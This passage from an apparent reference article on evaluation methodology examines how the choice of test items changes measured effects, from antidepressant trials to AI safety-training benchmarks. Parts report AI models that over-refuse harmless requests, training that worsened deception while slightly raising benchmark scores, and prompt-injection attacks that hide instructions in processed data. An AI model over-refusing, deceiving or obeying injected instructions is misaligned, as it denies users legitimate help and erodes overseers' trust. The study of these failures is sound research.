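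The trials enrolled 8,262 people, so this leaves out more than a third of them, including some who stopped because of side effects or because the treatment wasn't working. Random assignment therefore no longer fully determines who is in each group. If patients with severe insomnia or nausea were the most likely to quit, the drugs may look better on those symptoms than they should.

In a conventional analysis, patients on SSRIs had total scores 0.26 standard deviations lower than patients on placebo. The table gives the results for each item. The last column converts each effect from log-odds into a reduction in the odds of a worse rating.

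| Items | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17, assuming equal effects | −0.224 | 0.027 | 20% |
| All 17, allowing deviations | −0.204 | 0.052 | 18% |
| Six-item subscale | −0.376 | not reported | 31% |
| Other 11 items | −0.111 | 0.050 | 11% |

The deviations had a standard deviation of 0.18, almost as large as the average effect. Dividing 0.18 by the square root of 17 gives about 0.045, and combining this with the original standard error of 0.027 gives 0.052, as in the table. Most of the uncertainty about the average now comes from the choice of symptoms. Gilbert and colleagues compare the loss of precision to losing three quarters of the patients, but quadrupling the number of patients would only reduce the standard error from 0.052 to about 0.047.

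They also calculated a 95% range for the drug's effect on a new symptom similar to those on the scale, from −0.58 (a large improvement) to +0.17 (a moderate worsening). The same bell curve implies that about one new symptom in seven would get worse on the drug. Both figures assume that the 17 symptoms are random draws from a wider population, although nobody has listed that population or drawn from it.

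Combining different trials seems to explain only part of the variation. When the researchers analysed each trial separately, the standard deviation of the deviations was smaller but still averaged 0.13.

### Six symptoms or seventeen

The six-item subscale covers depressed mood, guilt, loss of interest in work and activities, slowed thought and movement, psychological anxiety, and general physical symptoms such as tiredness. The other 11 items include three kinds of insomnia, digestive and sexual problems, weight loss, agitation, and suicidal thoughts. Subscale membership explains about half the variance of the deviations.

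With the same drug and patients, a trial that reported only the six items would therefore show an effect almost twice as large as one that reported all 17. This is the correlation between selection and item effects that Meng's identity describes. Psychiatrists developed the subscale well before modern SSRIs reached the market, so they didn't choose its items to make those drugs look better. They wanted items that measured a single dimension of severity, and later attempts to do the same produced similar lists.

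There are good arguments for using only the six items. Older people often sleep badly whether or not they are depressed, so an insomnia item may stay high after the depression has gone. SSRIs can also cause insomnia, digestive trouble, loss of appetite and sexual problems, so a patient whose mood has recovered may get a worse rating on several of the other 11 items because of the drug. Other antidepressants, such as mirtazapine, make people sleepy and hungry, so the full scale could make them look better at treating depression than they are.

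But a patient who can't sleep is worse off whatever the cause, and many people would count lasting insomnia as part of being depressed. There is reason to prefer the six items for measuring the drug's effect on the disorder's core symptoms, and to keep the rest for measuring a patient's overall condition. The trial data show how much the measured effect depends on the choice of items, but deciding which symptoms count as depression requires a theory of the disorder or an outside criterion, such as whether patients consider themselves recovered. Gilbert and colleagues note that recovery as defined by the 17-item scale doesn't match patients' own judgements very well.

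### Comparing the average with a robust estimate

Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, provide a formal test for this dependence. They separate a treatment's effect on the construct, which they call impact, from any additional effects on particular items. Impact should also appear on other tests of the same construct, but the item-specific effects may not.

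Their test compares the ordinary average effect across all items with a robust estimate, which gives little or no weight to items whose effects are far from the majority. If the treatment affected only the construct, the two would differ only by chance. Suppose a treatment has an effect of 0.1 on eight items and 0.8 on two. The ordinary average is 0.24, while the robust estimate would be close to 0.1. If the gap is too large to be chance, the reported effect depends heavily on a few items.

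Halpin's project summary *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?* gives an example in which the overall effect was 0.157 standard deviations and the robust effect was 0.055. About two thirds of the overall effect therefore came from items on which the treatment had an unusually large effect.

The robust estimate assumes that most items reflect the treatment's effect on the construct. On the Hamilton scale, 11 of the 17 items belong to the group with the smaller average effect, so a robust estimate would probably be closer to −0.11 and treat some of the core symptoms as exceptions. Adding a few more core symptoms to the scale could move it towards the larger effect. The test can detect that an effect depends on particular items, but not whether those items are the ones that matter.

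### Tests written by the people running the trial

Education researchers often write their own tests to evaluate a new teaching method. Effects tend to be larger on these tests than on tests that somebody else developed.

Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, analysed 54 effects from 32 education trials. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations on independent tests and 0.24 on tests the researchers had developed. Few of the trials had item-level data for both kinds of test, so the gap of 0.14 could partly reflect other differences between trials. They also report that Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) found a gap of 0.24 to 0.32 when comparing the two kinds of test within the same studies. Halpin's summary gives average effects of 0.30 and 0.05, a gap of 0.25.

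A few items can have a large influence on a trial's measured effect. Ahmed and colleagues, whose work Gilbert and Soland cite, found a trial in which dropping a single item reduced the effect by 40%. On a 24-word vocabulary test, the average effect was about 0.5 standard deviations, but the effect on the word "settle" was over 3. If we treat the overall effect as a simple average, removing that word would lower it to about 0.4. The programme reportedly hadn't taught the word directly, so the large effect wasn't an obvious case of teaching to the test.

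The two analyses give different estimates of how much of the gap comes from such items. Halpin attributes 68% of it to item-specific effects. Gilbert and Soland found that item effects varied more on researchers' own tests, with a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.10 on independent tests. But adjusting for this reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12, or by about 15%.

The difference may come largely from what the studies adjusted for. Effects can vary across items because a few items showed a very large effect, which inflates the average, or because a few showed none, which lowers it. The standard deviation of the item effects can be the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how much particular items inflated the result. Halpin's measure accounts for the direction, but it depends on most items having measured the impact correctly. The studies also used different collections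 of trials.

A larger effect on the researchers' own test may be real. If a programme teaches fractions, a general mathematics test with two fractions items may miss most of what the pupils learned. But a test made entirely of the programme's own exercises can't show that pupils improved at mathematics in general. An AI company faces the same choice when it writes a safety test for the behaviour it has just trained. These trials are a reason to report results on an independent test as well, though we can't infer from the size of the gap in schools how large it would be for AI models.

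### What an experiment must assume about a hidden outcome

Researchers who want to draw conclusions about the construct itself need assumptions that connect it to the measures. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, set these out for experiments in social science. They write each measure Y as

Y = λη + ε

where η (eta) is the hidden outcome, λ is the measure's loading on it and ε is error. Chance must assign the treatment, and one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. Each measure must respond to the hidden outcome, and its errors must not depend on what that outcome is or would be under treatment. Finally, the treatment must affect the measures only through the hidden outcome. This last condition, the exclusion restriction, rules out the item-specific effects found in the trials.

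The relationship must also be linear, which is unrealistic for a single pass-or-fail item. Fu and Green suggest summing many such items before using the method. They fix the scale by setting one measure's λ to 1, so the effect on the hidden outcome has the same units as that measure.

Under these assumptions, a treatment that changes the hidden outcome by τ (tau) should change each measure by λτ, so the effects on two measures should have the same ratio as their loadings. Fu and Green checked this with an experiment in which canvassers talked to people at their doors about undocumented immigrants. One scale measured attitudes and another measured policy views. Views from before the experiment predicted the policy scale 1.55 times as strongly as the attitude scale. The full version of the conversation changed the two scales by 0.69 and 0.42, a ratio of 1.65.

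A formal test found no conflict with a single hidden outcome (p = 0.98). But each effect's standard error was more than a quarter of the effect's size, so a moderate conflict could have gone undetected. When the prediction clearly fails, Fu and Green recommend analysing the effect on each measure separately.

They also criticize hierarchical IRT, which estimates the item parameters and the treatment effect together, because it assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. In their simulation, a treatment raised every person's hidden outcome by exactly 2, and the method recovered this value. When they let the effect vary between people, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimates became substantially biased. One likely reason is that the method uses the spread of people within a group as its unit and assumes that this spread is the same with and without treatment,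 but in the second simulation the variance was twice as large among treated people as among untreated people.

The model in the SSRI study also assumes equal spread in both groups, but it takes its unit from the items, so it is probably less vulnerable to this problem. Fu and Green didn't test it.

Differences between items can also look like differences between people. Suppose a reading programme helps only with easy words. Strong readers already know those words, so weak readers' scores rise more, and the programme seems to work better for weak readers. In *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues found this problem in a trial with second-grade pupils. The effect seemed to depend on pupils' earlier ability, but the pattern arose because the effect varied with how easy the items were. Researchers would need to rule out the same explanation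 before claiming that safety training works best on the least cautious models.

### From patients to AI models

AI researchers have a large advantage over the people who run these trials. A developer can keep a copy of a model from before training and compare it with the trained version on the same items. In a trial, a patient takes either the drug or the placebo, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient over the same six weeks.

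Because a model can answer the same item many times, the developer can also estimate each item's gain directly, without assuming a bell curve. If a model passes an item about half the time and the developer runs it 100 times before training and 100 times after, the item's gain has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This noise adds to the spread of gains across items, but the developer can subtract its variance. If the observed standard deviation is 20 points, the real one is about √(20² − 7²), or 19.

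Fu and Green's check on ratios could also be useful. Suppose that, across many models, those that refuse 30 percentage points more harmful requests usually also refuse 20 points more harmless ones. If safety training produces both changes, a single shift in strictness could explain them, but strictness alone can't explain the first change without the second. In that case, a combined score would hide the most interesting result.

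AI studies often have few treated subjects. The SSRI study had thousands of patients, but a developer may train only one final model. Repeating the training with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, could produce different gains. Retesting one trained model doesn't show how much the gains vary between training runs.

The earlier formula for the standard error can include this uncertainty. Let r be the standard deviation of the average gain between training runs, R the number of runs, and N the number of items. If we ignore the noise in individual answers and any differences between runs in which items gain most, the standard error of the method's average gain is roughly

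√(r²/R + σ²/N)

If r is 3 points for the invented suite of 100 items, where the item gains had a standard deviation of 19 points, the standard error with one training run is 3.6 points. Using 1,000 items reduces it only to 3.1, but training four models and testing them on the original 100 items reduces it to 2.4. Precision is limited here by the number of training runs, rather than by the number of symptoms as in the antidepressant trials, and another run usually costs far more than another item.

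A comparison of the model before and after training also lacks a placebo group. If the developer changed the model's answer format during the same stage of training, the measured gain includes the effect of that change. The developer could match the trials more closely by training several copies of the starting model with the safety data and several without it, keeping everything else the same. The developer could then check whether the same items have unusually large or small gains in every safety-trained copy. Deviations that recur probably come from the training method, while those in only one copy may be due to chance in that run.

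## Whether item choice changes the apparent effect of safety training

Nobody appears to have published a direct experiment on this question, which would measure the gain from safety training on a full suite, then measure it again after dropping or reweighting items using IRT or factor analysis. Ai2 researchers ran a partly similar test, keeping only the 10% of items that best separated models. On those items, the models' relative strength on safety looked nearly the same as on the full set. But this again compared different models, not one model before and after training.

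The closest evidence comes from studies that measured the effect of the same training on several benchmarks. Dropping a whole benchmark from an average is a coarse kind of item selection, and Meng's identity also applies to it. But benchmarks often differ in their judges and scoring rules as well as their items, so we can't attribute every difference in their results to the items.

### Olmo 3's safety scores, averaged in different ways

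Ai2's technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists scores on ten safety benchmarks after successive stages of training. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good answers. These stages teach many skills besides safety, so the changes in scores don't isolate the effect of safety training.

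The averages in the next two tables are this reference's calculations from Ai2's published scores. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Each figure in the first table is a model's average after RL minus its average after SFT. The over-refusal column gives half the weight to WildJailbreak's harmless prompts and half to the mean of seven sets of mostly harmful requests. It leaves out BBQ and WMDP, and also XSTest, whose single score mixes harmful and harmless prompts. The last two columns separate the six benchmarks Ai2 used while developing the models from the four it held out.

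| Model | All ten | Without BBQ and WMDP | Over-refusal at half weight | Six development benchmarks | Four unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | +3.3 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 | +0.8 |
| 32B Think, version 3.0 | +2.1 | +3.6 | +2.5 | +4.0 | −0.7 |
| 32B Think, version 3.1 | +11.4 | +15.9 | +7.9 | +18.7 | +0.5 |
| 7B Instruct | −1.4 | −2.1 | +2.8 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| 32B Instruct, version 3.1 | −2.4 | −2.4 | +3.3 | −2.6 | −2.1 |

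Dropping BBQ and WMDP changes the size of most of the gains but none of their signs. Ai2 found that both benchmarks depend mostly on reasoning ability, which is a reason to drop them whatever the effect on the results. *Safetywashing* warned that growing capability could inflate safety scores, but in Olmo 3 it probably lowered the WMDP score. That score fell for every model in the table, which hid part of the gain on other benchmarks. Removing the two benchmarks makes the gain about 70% larger for version 3.0 of the 32B Think model.

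Giving over-refusal half the weight reverses the sign for both Instruct models. Between SFT and the end of training, the 7B Instruct model's average on harmful requests fell by 4.2 points, but it helped with 9.9 points more of the harmless ones. If the two changes have sizes h and b and opposite signs, they cancel when the harmless prompts have a weight of

h / (h + b)

This is 4.2/14.1, or about 30%, for the 7B Instruct model and about 31% for the 32B one. Harmless prompts make up about a tenth of Ai2's average, counting half of WildJailbreak and just over half of XSTest. The later training therefore appears to help if harmless prompts get a third of the total weight, half as much as harmful requests, but Ai2's weighting shows a decline.

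Half of this average comes from only 250 harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The sampling error for the change on those prompts is about 2 points, or about 1 point once halved in the average, so the reversed results of +2.8 and +3.3 are probably not just chance. The new order of the models is less certain. The 32B Instruct model rises from last place to second, but the models in second to fifth place are within a point of one another.

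The largest difference between columns is for version 3.1 of the 32B Think model, which gained 18.7 points on the development benchmarks and 0.5 on the unseen ones. Most of that gap comes from the choice of unseen benchmarks, not from the model learning to pass particular tests. ToxiGen was already at 100 and couldn't rise, while BBQ fell by 5.1 points and WMDP by 7.5. StrongReject, the only one of the four that tests resistance to jailbreaks, rose by 14.6. The improvement in jailbreak resistance therefore mostly carried over to new tests, even though the unseen average rose by only 0.5.

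The second table shows the change in each stage after SFT.

| Model | Stage | All ten | Without BBQ and WMDP | Over-refusal at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | DPO | +0.7 | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| 7B Think | RL | +2.6 | +2.8 | +2.2 |
| 32B Think | DPO | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 32B Think | RL, version 3.0 | +2.4 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 32B Think | RL, version 3.1 | +11.8 | +15.3 | +7.3 |
| 7B Instruct | DPO | −0.2 | −0.2 | +3.3 |
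| 7B Instruct | RL | −1.2 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| 32B Instruct | DPO | −2.9 | −3.1 | +2.8 |
| 32B Instruct | RL | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.5 |

Nearly all of the reversal in the Instruct models happened during DPO. In the 32B model, DPO lowered the score on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts from 83.5 to 51.5 and raised the score on its harmless ones from 86.9 to 99.6. RL then changed all three averages by similar small amounts. A developer using the first column to decide whether to keep the DPO stage would reach the opposite conclusion from one using the last column. Any of the three columns would lead to the same conclusion about RL.

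### Changes in size

*Olmo 3* gives no safety scores from before SFT, when a large part of the change may have happened. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7B models from the base model onwards. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't gone through the later stages. They used two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the final answers. The table gives the percentage judged unsafe.

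| Model | Requests | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 7B Instruct | AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| 7B Think | SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| 7B Think | AILuminate | 35.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

The full course of training reduced the Instruct model's rate of unsafe answers by 35.1 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 25.6 on AILuminate. The same judge scored both sets, so the difference probably comes mostly from the requests. The changes in log-odds also differ (2.8 and 1.6), so the percentage scale alone doesn't explain it. SFT made the model much safer on both sets, although some of the drop in unsafe answers may simply reflect a text predictor learning to behave like an assistant.

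The same items can also give different results in translation. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared the refusal rates of aligned and unaligned versions of models on XSTest. For Gemma 3 27B, the aligned version refused 9 percentage points more in Chinese and 21 points more in Thai. For Llama 3.3 70B, the aligned version refused 1 point less in English and 7 points more in Arabic. An evaluator who tested Llama only in English would have missed the increase in Arabic, though the one-point fall in English is too small to count as a reversal.

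A gain can almost disappear on a benchmark that the developer didn't target. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied whether AI agents could find ways to train away ten kinds of failure in small open models. The failures included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. For each failure, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents.

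Before including a benchmark, they read about 25 of its items and 25 model answers. They then required at least 25 items they could score and a starting score between 0.05 and 0.9, so that the model had room to improve but could plausibly do the task. For each failure, they picked the model with the most room to improve among those that met these conditions. These rules are sensible for testing whether a method can work, but they favour large gains. The gain would have been smaller for a model that already rarely showed the failure, or on a benchmark the model nearly always passed.

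Chen and colleagues measure a gain on a benchmark by how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score the training closes. Rises from 60% to 80% and from 90% to 95% both close half the gap. They combine these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so the combined score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

To see why several benchmarks were needed, one team of agents worked with a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a model processes. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two prompt-injection benchmarks it hadn't seen. A plain average of the three would be about 20%, while the geometric mean rule would give zero. A reader could therefore call the same training a large success, a modest one or a failure, depending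 on which benchmark they looked at and how they combined the scores.

A change of prompt may produce a large gain on harmful requests without any training. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' prompt asking for maximum caution raised HarmBench ability by a median of 1.69 units, and by as much as 3.94. If a model refused a request with a discrimination of 1 half the time, a rise of 1.69 would increase its refusal rate on that request to 84%. The measured gain could include a shift of this size if a developer changes the system prompt during the training period.

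Person-fit, an IRT check for unusual patterns of answers such as failing easy items and passing hard ones, usually missed this shift. When the prompt made a model more cautious on every request, the check flagged 35% of runs, compared with the 10% of ordinary models it was set to flag by mistake. A model that has become more cautious about everything gives much the same answers as one that was always that strict. To distinguish general caution from better judgement about harm, an evaluator needs to include harmless requests in the test.

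### Changes in the ranking of training methods

Developers comparing training methods may care more about which method does best than about the exact size of each gain. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compared several methods on factual accuracy, safety and three other qualities. DPO and KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad, did best on factual accuracy. DPO and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did best on safety. A suite with many truthfulness items would therefore tend to favour KTO over PPO, while one with many harmful requests would tend to favour PPO. DPO did well on both qualities, so the case for choosing it depends less on the mix of items.

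Chen and colleagues found a clearer reversal between two methods for reducing sycophancy. One came from their ordinary search, and the other from a search in which agents could train only methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently surprising. The surprising method scored higher on the benchmarks the agents were working with. The researchers then tested both methods with Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke a failure and scores the target's responses. There, the surprising method did worse than the ordinary one and only slightly better than no training.

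Differences between leading methods also shrank in the audits. On deception, the method with the highest benchmark score received 5.7 on Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard received 5.4, and each figure had a margin of error of about 0.6. A method from near the bottom received 8.1, so the benchmarks still helped identify poor methods, but they were much less useful for choosing the best of the good ones. This is probably partly because luck contributes to the top score in a long list.

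We often can't compare safety methods because their developers test them on different items. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, give the example of SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two widely cited ways of preserving a model's safety while training it for a new task. Each method's developers used their own harmful questions and judge, so the published results show that each method helped on its own test, but not which one works better.

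Rankings of finished models can vary even more. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks for agents and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. W was 0.10, below the average of about 0.25 expected from four random rankings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but scored at the unsafe end of the scale on AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack them. With 12 models and about 50 items on most of the benchmarks, the study is too small to rule out some agreement. It also compares models whose developers differ in many ways, so it is only indirect evidence about training methods.

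Ai2's published scores include a more extreme example of a ranking that depends on how much over-refusal counts. K2-V2 70B Instruct refused 99.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts but helped with only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Its average over all ten benchmarks works out to 84.7, ahead of Olmo 3.1 32B Think at 81.0. With over-refusal at half weight, K2-V2 scores 51.5 and Olmo scores 88.3. If K2-V2 had been produced by further training Olmo, that training would appear to have caused either a small gain or a very large loss, depending on the weighting.

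### Changes of sign

Vishnubhotla and colleagues report the clearest reversal. They trained four small models on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics, and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests from four sets. After training on mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than before on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 prompts selected for clearly harmful intent. The model and the judge were the same, so the difference must come from the requests or from chance. Before this training, only 5.1% of the model's answers to the full set were harmful, and small changes at such low rates are easy to reverse.

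This was ordinary fine-tuning, not safety training, but it still matters for safety research because developers want to know whether teaching a model a new skill has damaged its safety and whether a protective method has prevented the damage. Researchers using only SORRY-Bench would have found no damage, so they could not have tested whether a method prevented it.

Changing the judge had similar effects. As Llama 3.2 1B was trained on general instructions, the share of its answers that a harmfulness classifier labeled unsafe fell, while the share that a refusal classifier labeled compliant rose. Both results can be true, since a model can comply with a request by giving a harmless answer. Whether the model appears to have become safer therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants harmless answers or refusals.

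Training can also change a model so much that its scores on the same items before and after training don't measure the same thing. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions, it started answering safety questions with single letters. The classifier judged many of these letters unsafe, even though a single letter can't tell anyone how to commit a crime. In the version with the best task accuracy, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that two of its evaluation tools failed after training changed the style of a model's output.

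Latif and colleagues' results contain a weaker reversal for a version of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 35.1% on SORRY-Bench but rose from 35.4% to 39.2% on AILuminate. The researchers collected one answer to each of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests, so a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. Similarly, training the Think model further after SFT reduced unsafe answers by 1.3 points on SORRY-Bench and increased them by 1.5 on AILuminate, but these changes are too small to show which direction is right.

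The most serious sign changes come from over-refusal, because a developer can produce them by optimizing for the wrong items. Chen and colleagues had agents work on one jailbreak benchmark at a time and rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without that check, the rejected methods would have looked like the best safety training. They closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods. The worst of the trained models helped with only 6% of harmless requests, far below the required 58%.

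Training can also slightly improve benchmark scores while worsening the behavior it was meant to reduce. One of the weakest methods for reducing deception had a slightly positive score on the agents' benchmarks, but the model trained with it scored 8.1 in the Petri audits, significantly worse statistically than the untrained model's 7.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that a barely positive benchmark score isn't by itself evidence of a safety gain.

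### When a gain is large and broad

A developer could reply that these reversals involve small or uneven gains, and that any reasonable test would show a large improvement across many kinds of item. Much of the evidence supports this. SFT greatly reduced Olmo 3's unsafe answers on both sets of requests used by Latif and colleagues. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that safety training substantially improved scores on WildChat and StrongReject, which agreed with its main results on a third benchmark. It also found that subsequent training on just 100 harmless examples removed most of the improvement on WildChat and StrongReject.

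Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence for the reply. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score on the agents' benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Methods selected for further tests kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the failure in almost all of the Petri audits. The agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, whereas methods developed on a single jailbreak benchmark produced almost no average change on the others. Developing a method on several benchmarks therefore seems to matter a great deal for whether its gains carry over to new ones.

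But these hidden benchmarks test whether a gain extends to new examples of the same failure. For power seeking, the hidden items were other games from a benchmark the agents had already worked with. For privacy, they were items about a different regulation, and for jailbreaks, harmful requests from another benchmark. Success on such items is good evidence that the model didn't just learn the original test, but it doesn't show whether the same training made the model worse on other kinds of items.

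The reply works only if "broad" means that training raises scores on every kind of item. In that case, no choice of weights can turn the average gain into a loss. If training lowers scores on even one kind, a test with enough of those items will show a loss. Version 3.1 of Olmo's 32B Think model gained 22.7 points on harmful requests after SFT and lost 6.9 on WildJailbreak's harmless ones. The harmless prompts would need about 77% of the weight to cancel the gain, compared with about 30% for the Instruct models. Few people would give them that much, so a large gain is much harder to reverse, although its size still depends on the weights.

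Saturated items can make even a large, broad improvement look small. On the three saturated sets that Stewart and colleagues set aside, training could add at most 6 to 8 points to an average model's score, and less to a strong model's. A developer who used only these sets might conclude that a new method does almost nothing, while one who added HarmBench might see a substantial gain.

Whether a gain appears to come without harm to other capabilities also depends on the items used to check for harm. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced scores on three capability tests, one of which used 200 IFEval prompts to measure how well models follow precise instructions. With so few prompts, this test could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. None of the ten reported methods failed it, but the IFEval score fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five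 of them. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. The training probably made the models worse at following instructions, even though no single comparison included enough prompts to show it.

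## Choosing items when the construct is not agreed

Whether the later stages of training made Olmo 3's Instruct models safer depended on how much weight the average gave to unnecessary refusals. IRT and factor analysis use the response matrix to give each item a number that looks like a weight, but we can't use these numbers to decide what safety is. An item gets a high discrimination or factor loading when the models that pass it also tend to pass the other items. Anything that affects many answers at once can produce this agreement, whether or not it is safety. An evaluator who selects items by their agreement has therefore also selected a cause, and needs a reason from outside the response matrix to call that cause safety.

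### Testing the argument

Most selection methods favor items that agree with the rest of the test. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, point out that items with high discrimination usually also correlate strongly with the other items. Selecting items by Fisher information therefore tends to keep much the same items as older methods based directly on correlations.

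Some methods select items for variety instead. In *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* (2022), Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues built three 75-item tests of health knowledge, and chose the items for one of them to keep the average correlation between items on the same topic low. But a weak correlation doesn't show whether an item covers a neglected part of the construct or is faulty.

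Steger and colleagues could use this rule because they had already decided which items belonged. They asked 39 people from health-related occupations to judge 437 candidate items, and kept the 273 that at least 70% of these judges considered to be about health. Three raters then sorted these items into five topics, and the researchers dropped the 32 on which the raters disagreed. A panel could screen safety items in the same way, but it would tend to remove the items people disagree about, such as the nurse's question about painkillers, so the finished suite couldn't show whether training had changed the model's behaviour on them.

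Items can agree for reasons other than safety, such as general caution, a lenient judge or a shared ancestor among the models. Disagreement between items is more informative. For example, the HarmBench results of Stewart and colleagues are evidence against a single ability underlying all the answers. Item statistics can therefore help reject a proposed construct, but they can't determine which construct to choose.

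The matrix can't be used to determine whether refusing the nurse should count as safe or unsafe, because the 2PL fits equally well either way. The chance of failing an item is 1 − σ(a(θ − b)), which equals σ(−a(θ − b)), so swapping "pass" and "fail" on one item and changing the sign of its discrimination leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. An analyst who allows only positive discriminations would get a worse fit under one of the two keys, but only because the item then disagrees with most of the others, and which items are in the majority depends on who wrote the suite.

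Evaluators can go beyond the response matrix to find out why results on the items agree. They can rescore the answers with another judge, ask the model to be more cautious, or train copies of it with and without safety data. But even if these experiments showed conclusively that the items all measure a tendency to refuse, someone would still have to decide whether "safety" should mean that tendency.

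### When more agreement lowers validity

Agreement between items makes a test more reliable, but past a certain point, more agreement makes the test less valid. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954.

*What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) explains the paradox with an earlier argument by Ledyard Tucker. Suppose a test has 20 items of equal difficulty. If the items were perfectly correlated, a model that passed one would pass them all, so the only possible scores would be 0 and 20. The test would separate the stronger models from the weaker ones but would not measure differences within either group.

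The table shows this for models whose abilities are normally distributed and that pass each item half the time on average. The calculation uses a variant of the 2PL that replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal function. Cronbach's alpha is a common estimate of reliability, calculated from how strongly the items correlate.

| Average correlation between items | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation of score with ability |
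|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure here because the relationship between score and ability is curved. With a suitable measure, the paradox still occurs but over a smaller range, and he thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real tests. It is probably uncommon in AI benchmarks too, since their items vary in difficulty, although fifty copies of one jailbreak template could come close to producing it.

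Steger and colleagues use the same name for another effect, which matters more for safety. Selecting items that agree strongly can narrow a test until it covers only part of its construct. Suppose a test has n items with equal variance, each correlating at c with an outside criterion and at r with every other item. The total score's correlation with the criterion is

c × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

If five items each correlate at c = 0.25 with the criterion, the sum of their standardized scores correlates with it at 0.32 when the items correlate at 0.5 with one another, and at 0.42 when they correlate at 0.2. The first figure is lower because items that agree strongly mostly repeat the same information about the criterion.

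Smits and colleagues found a difference of about this size in real data. They made two five-item versions, with one item in common, from ten items of a 20-item depression questionnaire answered by 242 patients. They chose the first version's items for how well they agreed with each other, and the second's for their correlation with a diagnosis from a clinical interview. The first version had an alpha of 0.80 and correlated at 0.33 with the diagnosis. The second had an alpha of 0.63 but correlated at 0.40, as high as the full questionnaire. Some of the second version's advantage may be luck, because they chose the items and calculated the correlations using the same patients.

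They also describe how Devine and colleagues used IRT to build a bank of depression items and excluded physical symptoms such as loss of appetite, which didn't fit the model. Older questionnaires that kept such symptoms were more sensitive to changes in patients' condition. In the antidepressant trials, by contrast, leaving out sleep, digestion and weight made the drugs' effect look larger, so narrowing a test can enlarge or shrink a measured change.

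Reliability still matters, because a test's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of its true reliability. But alpha can badly underestimate reliability when items measure different things. Smits and colleagues show that it can be as low as zero when the true reliability is 0.8. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a comment on a checklist for questionnaire research, also rejects the rule that a test must be shown to be reliable before it can be valid. A safety suite that mixes behaviours may have a low alpha and still give almost the same scores when repeated, which developers can check by running it twice.

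### The critique of short forms

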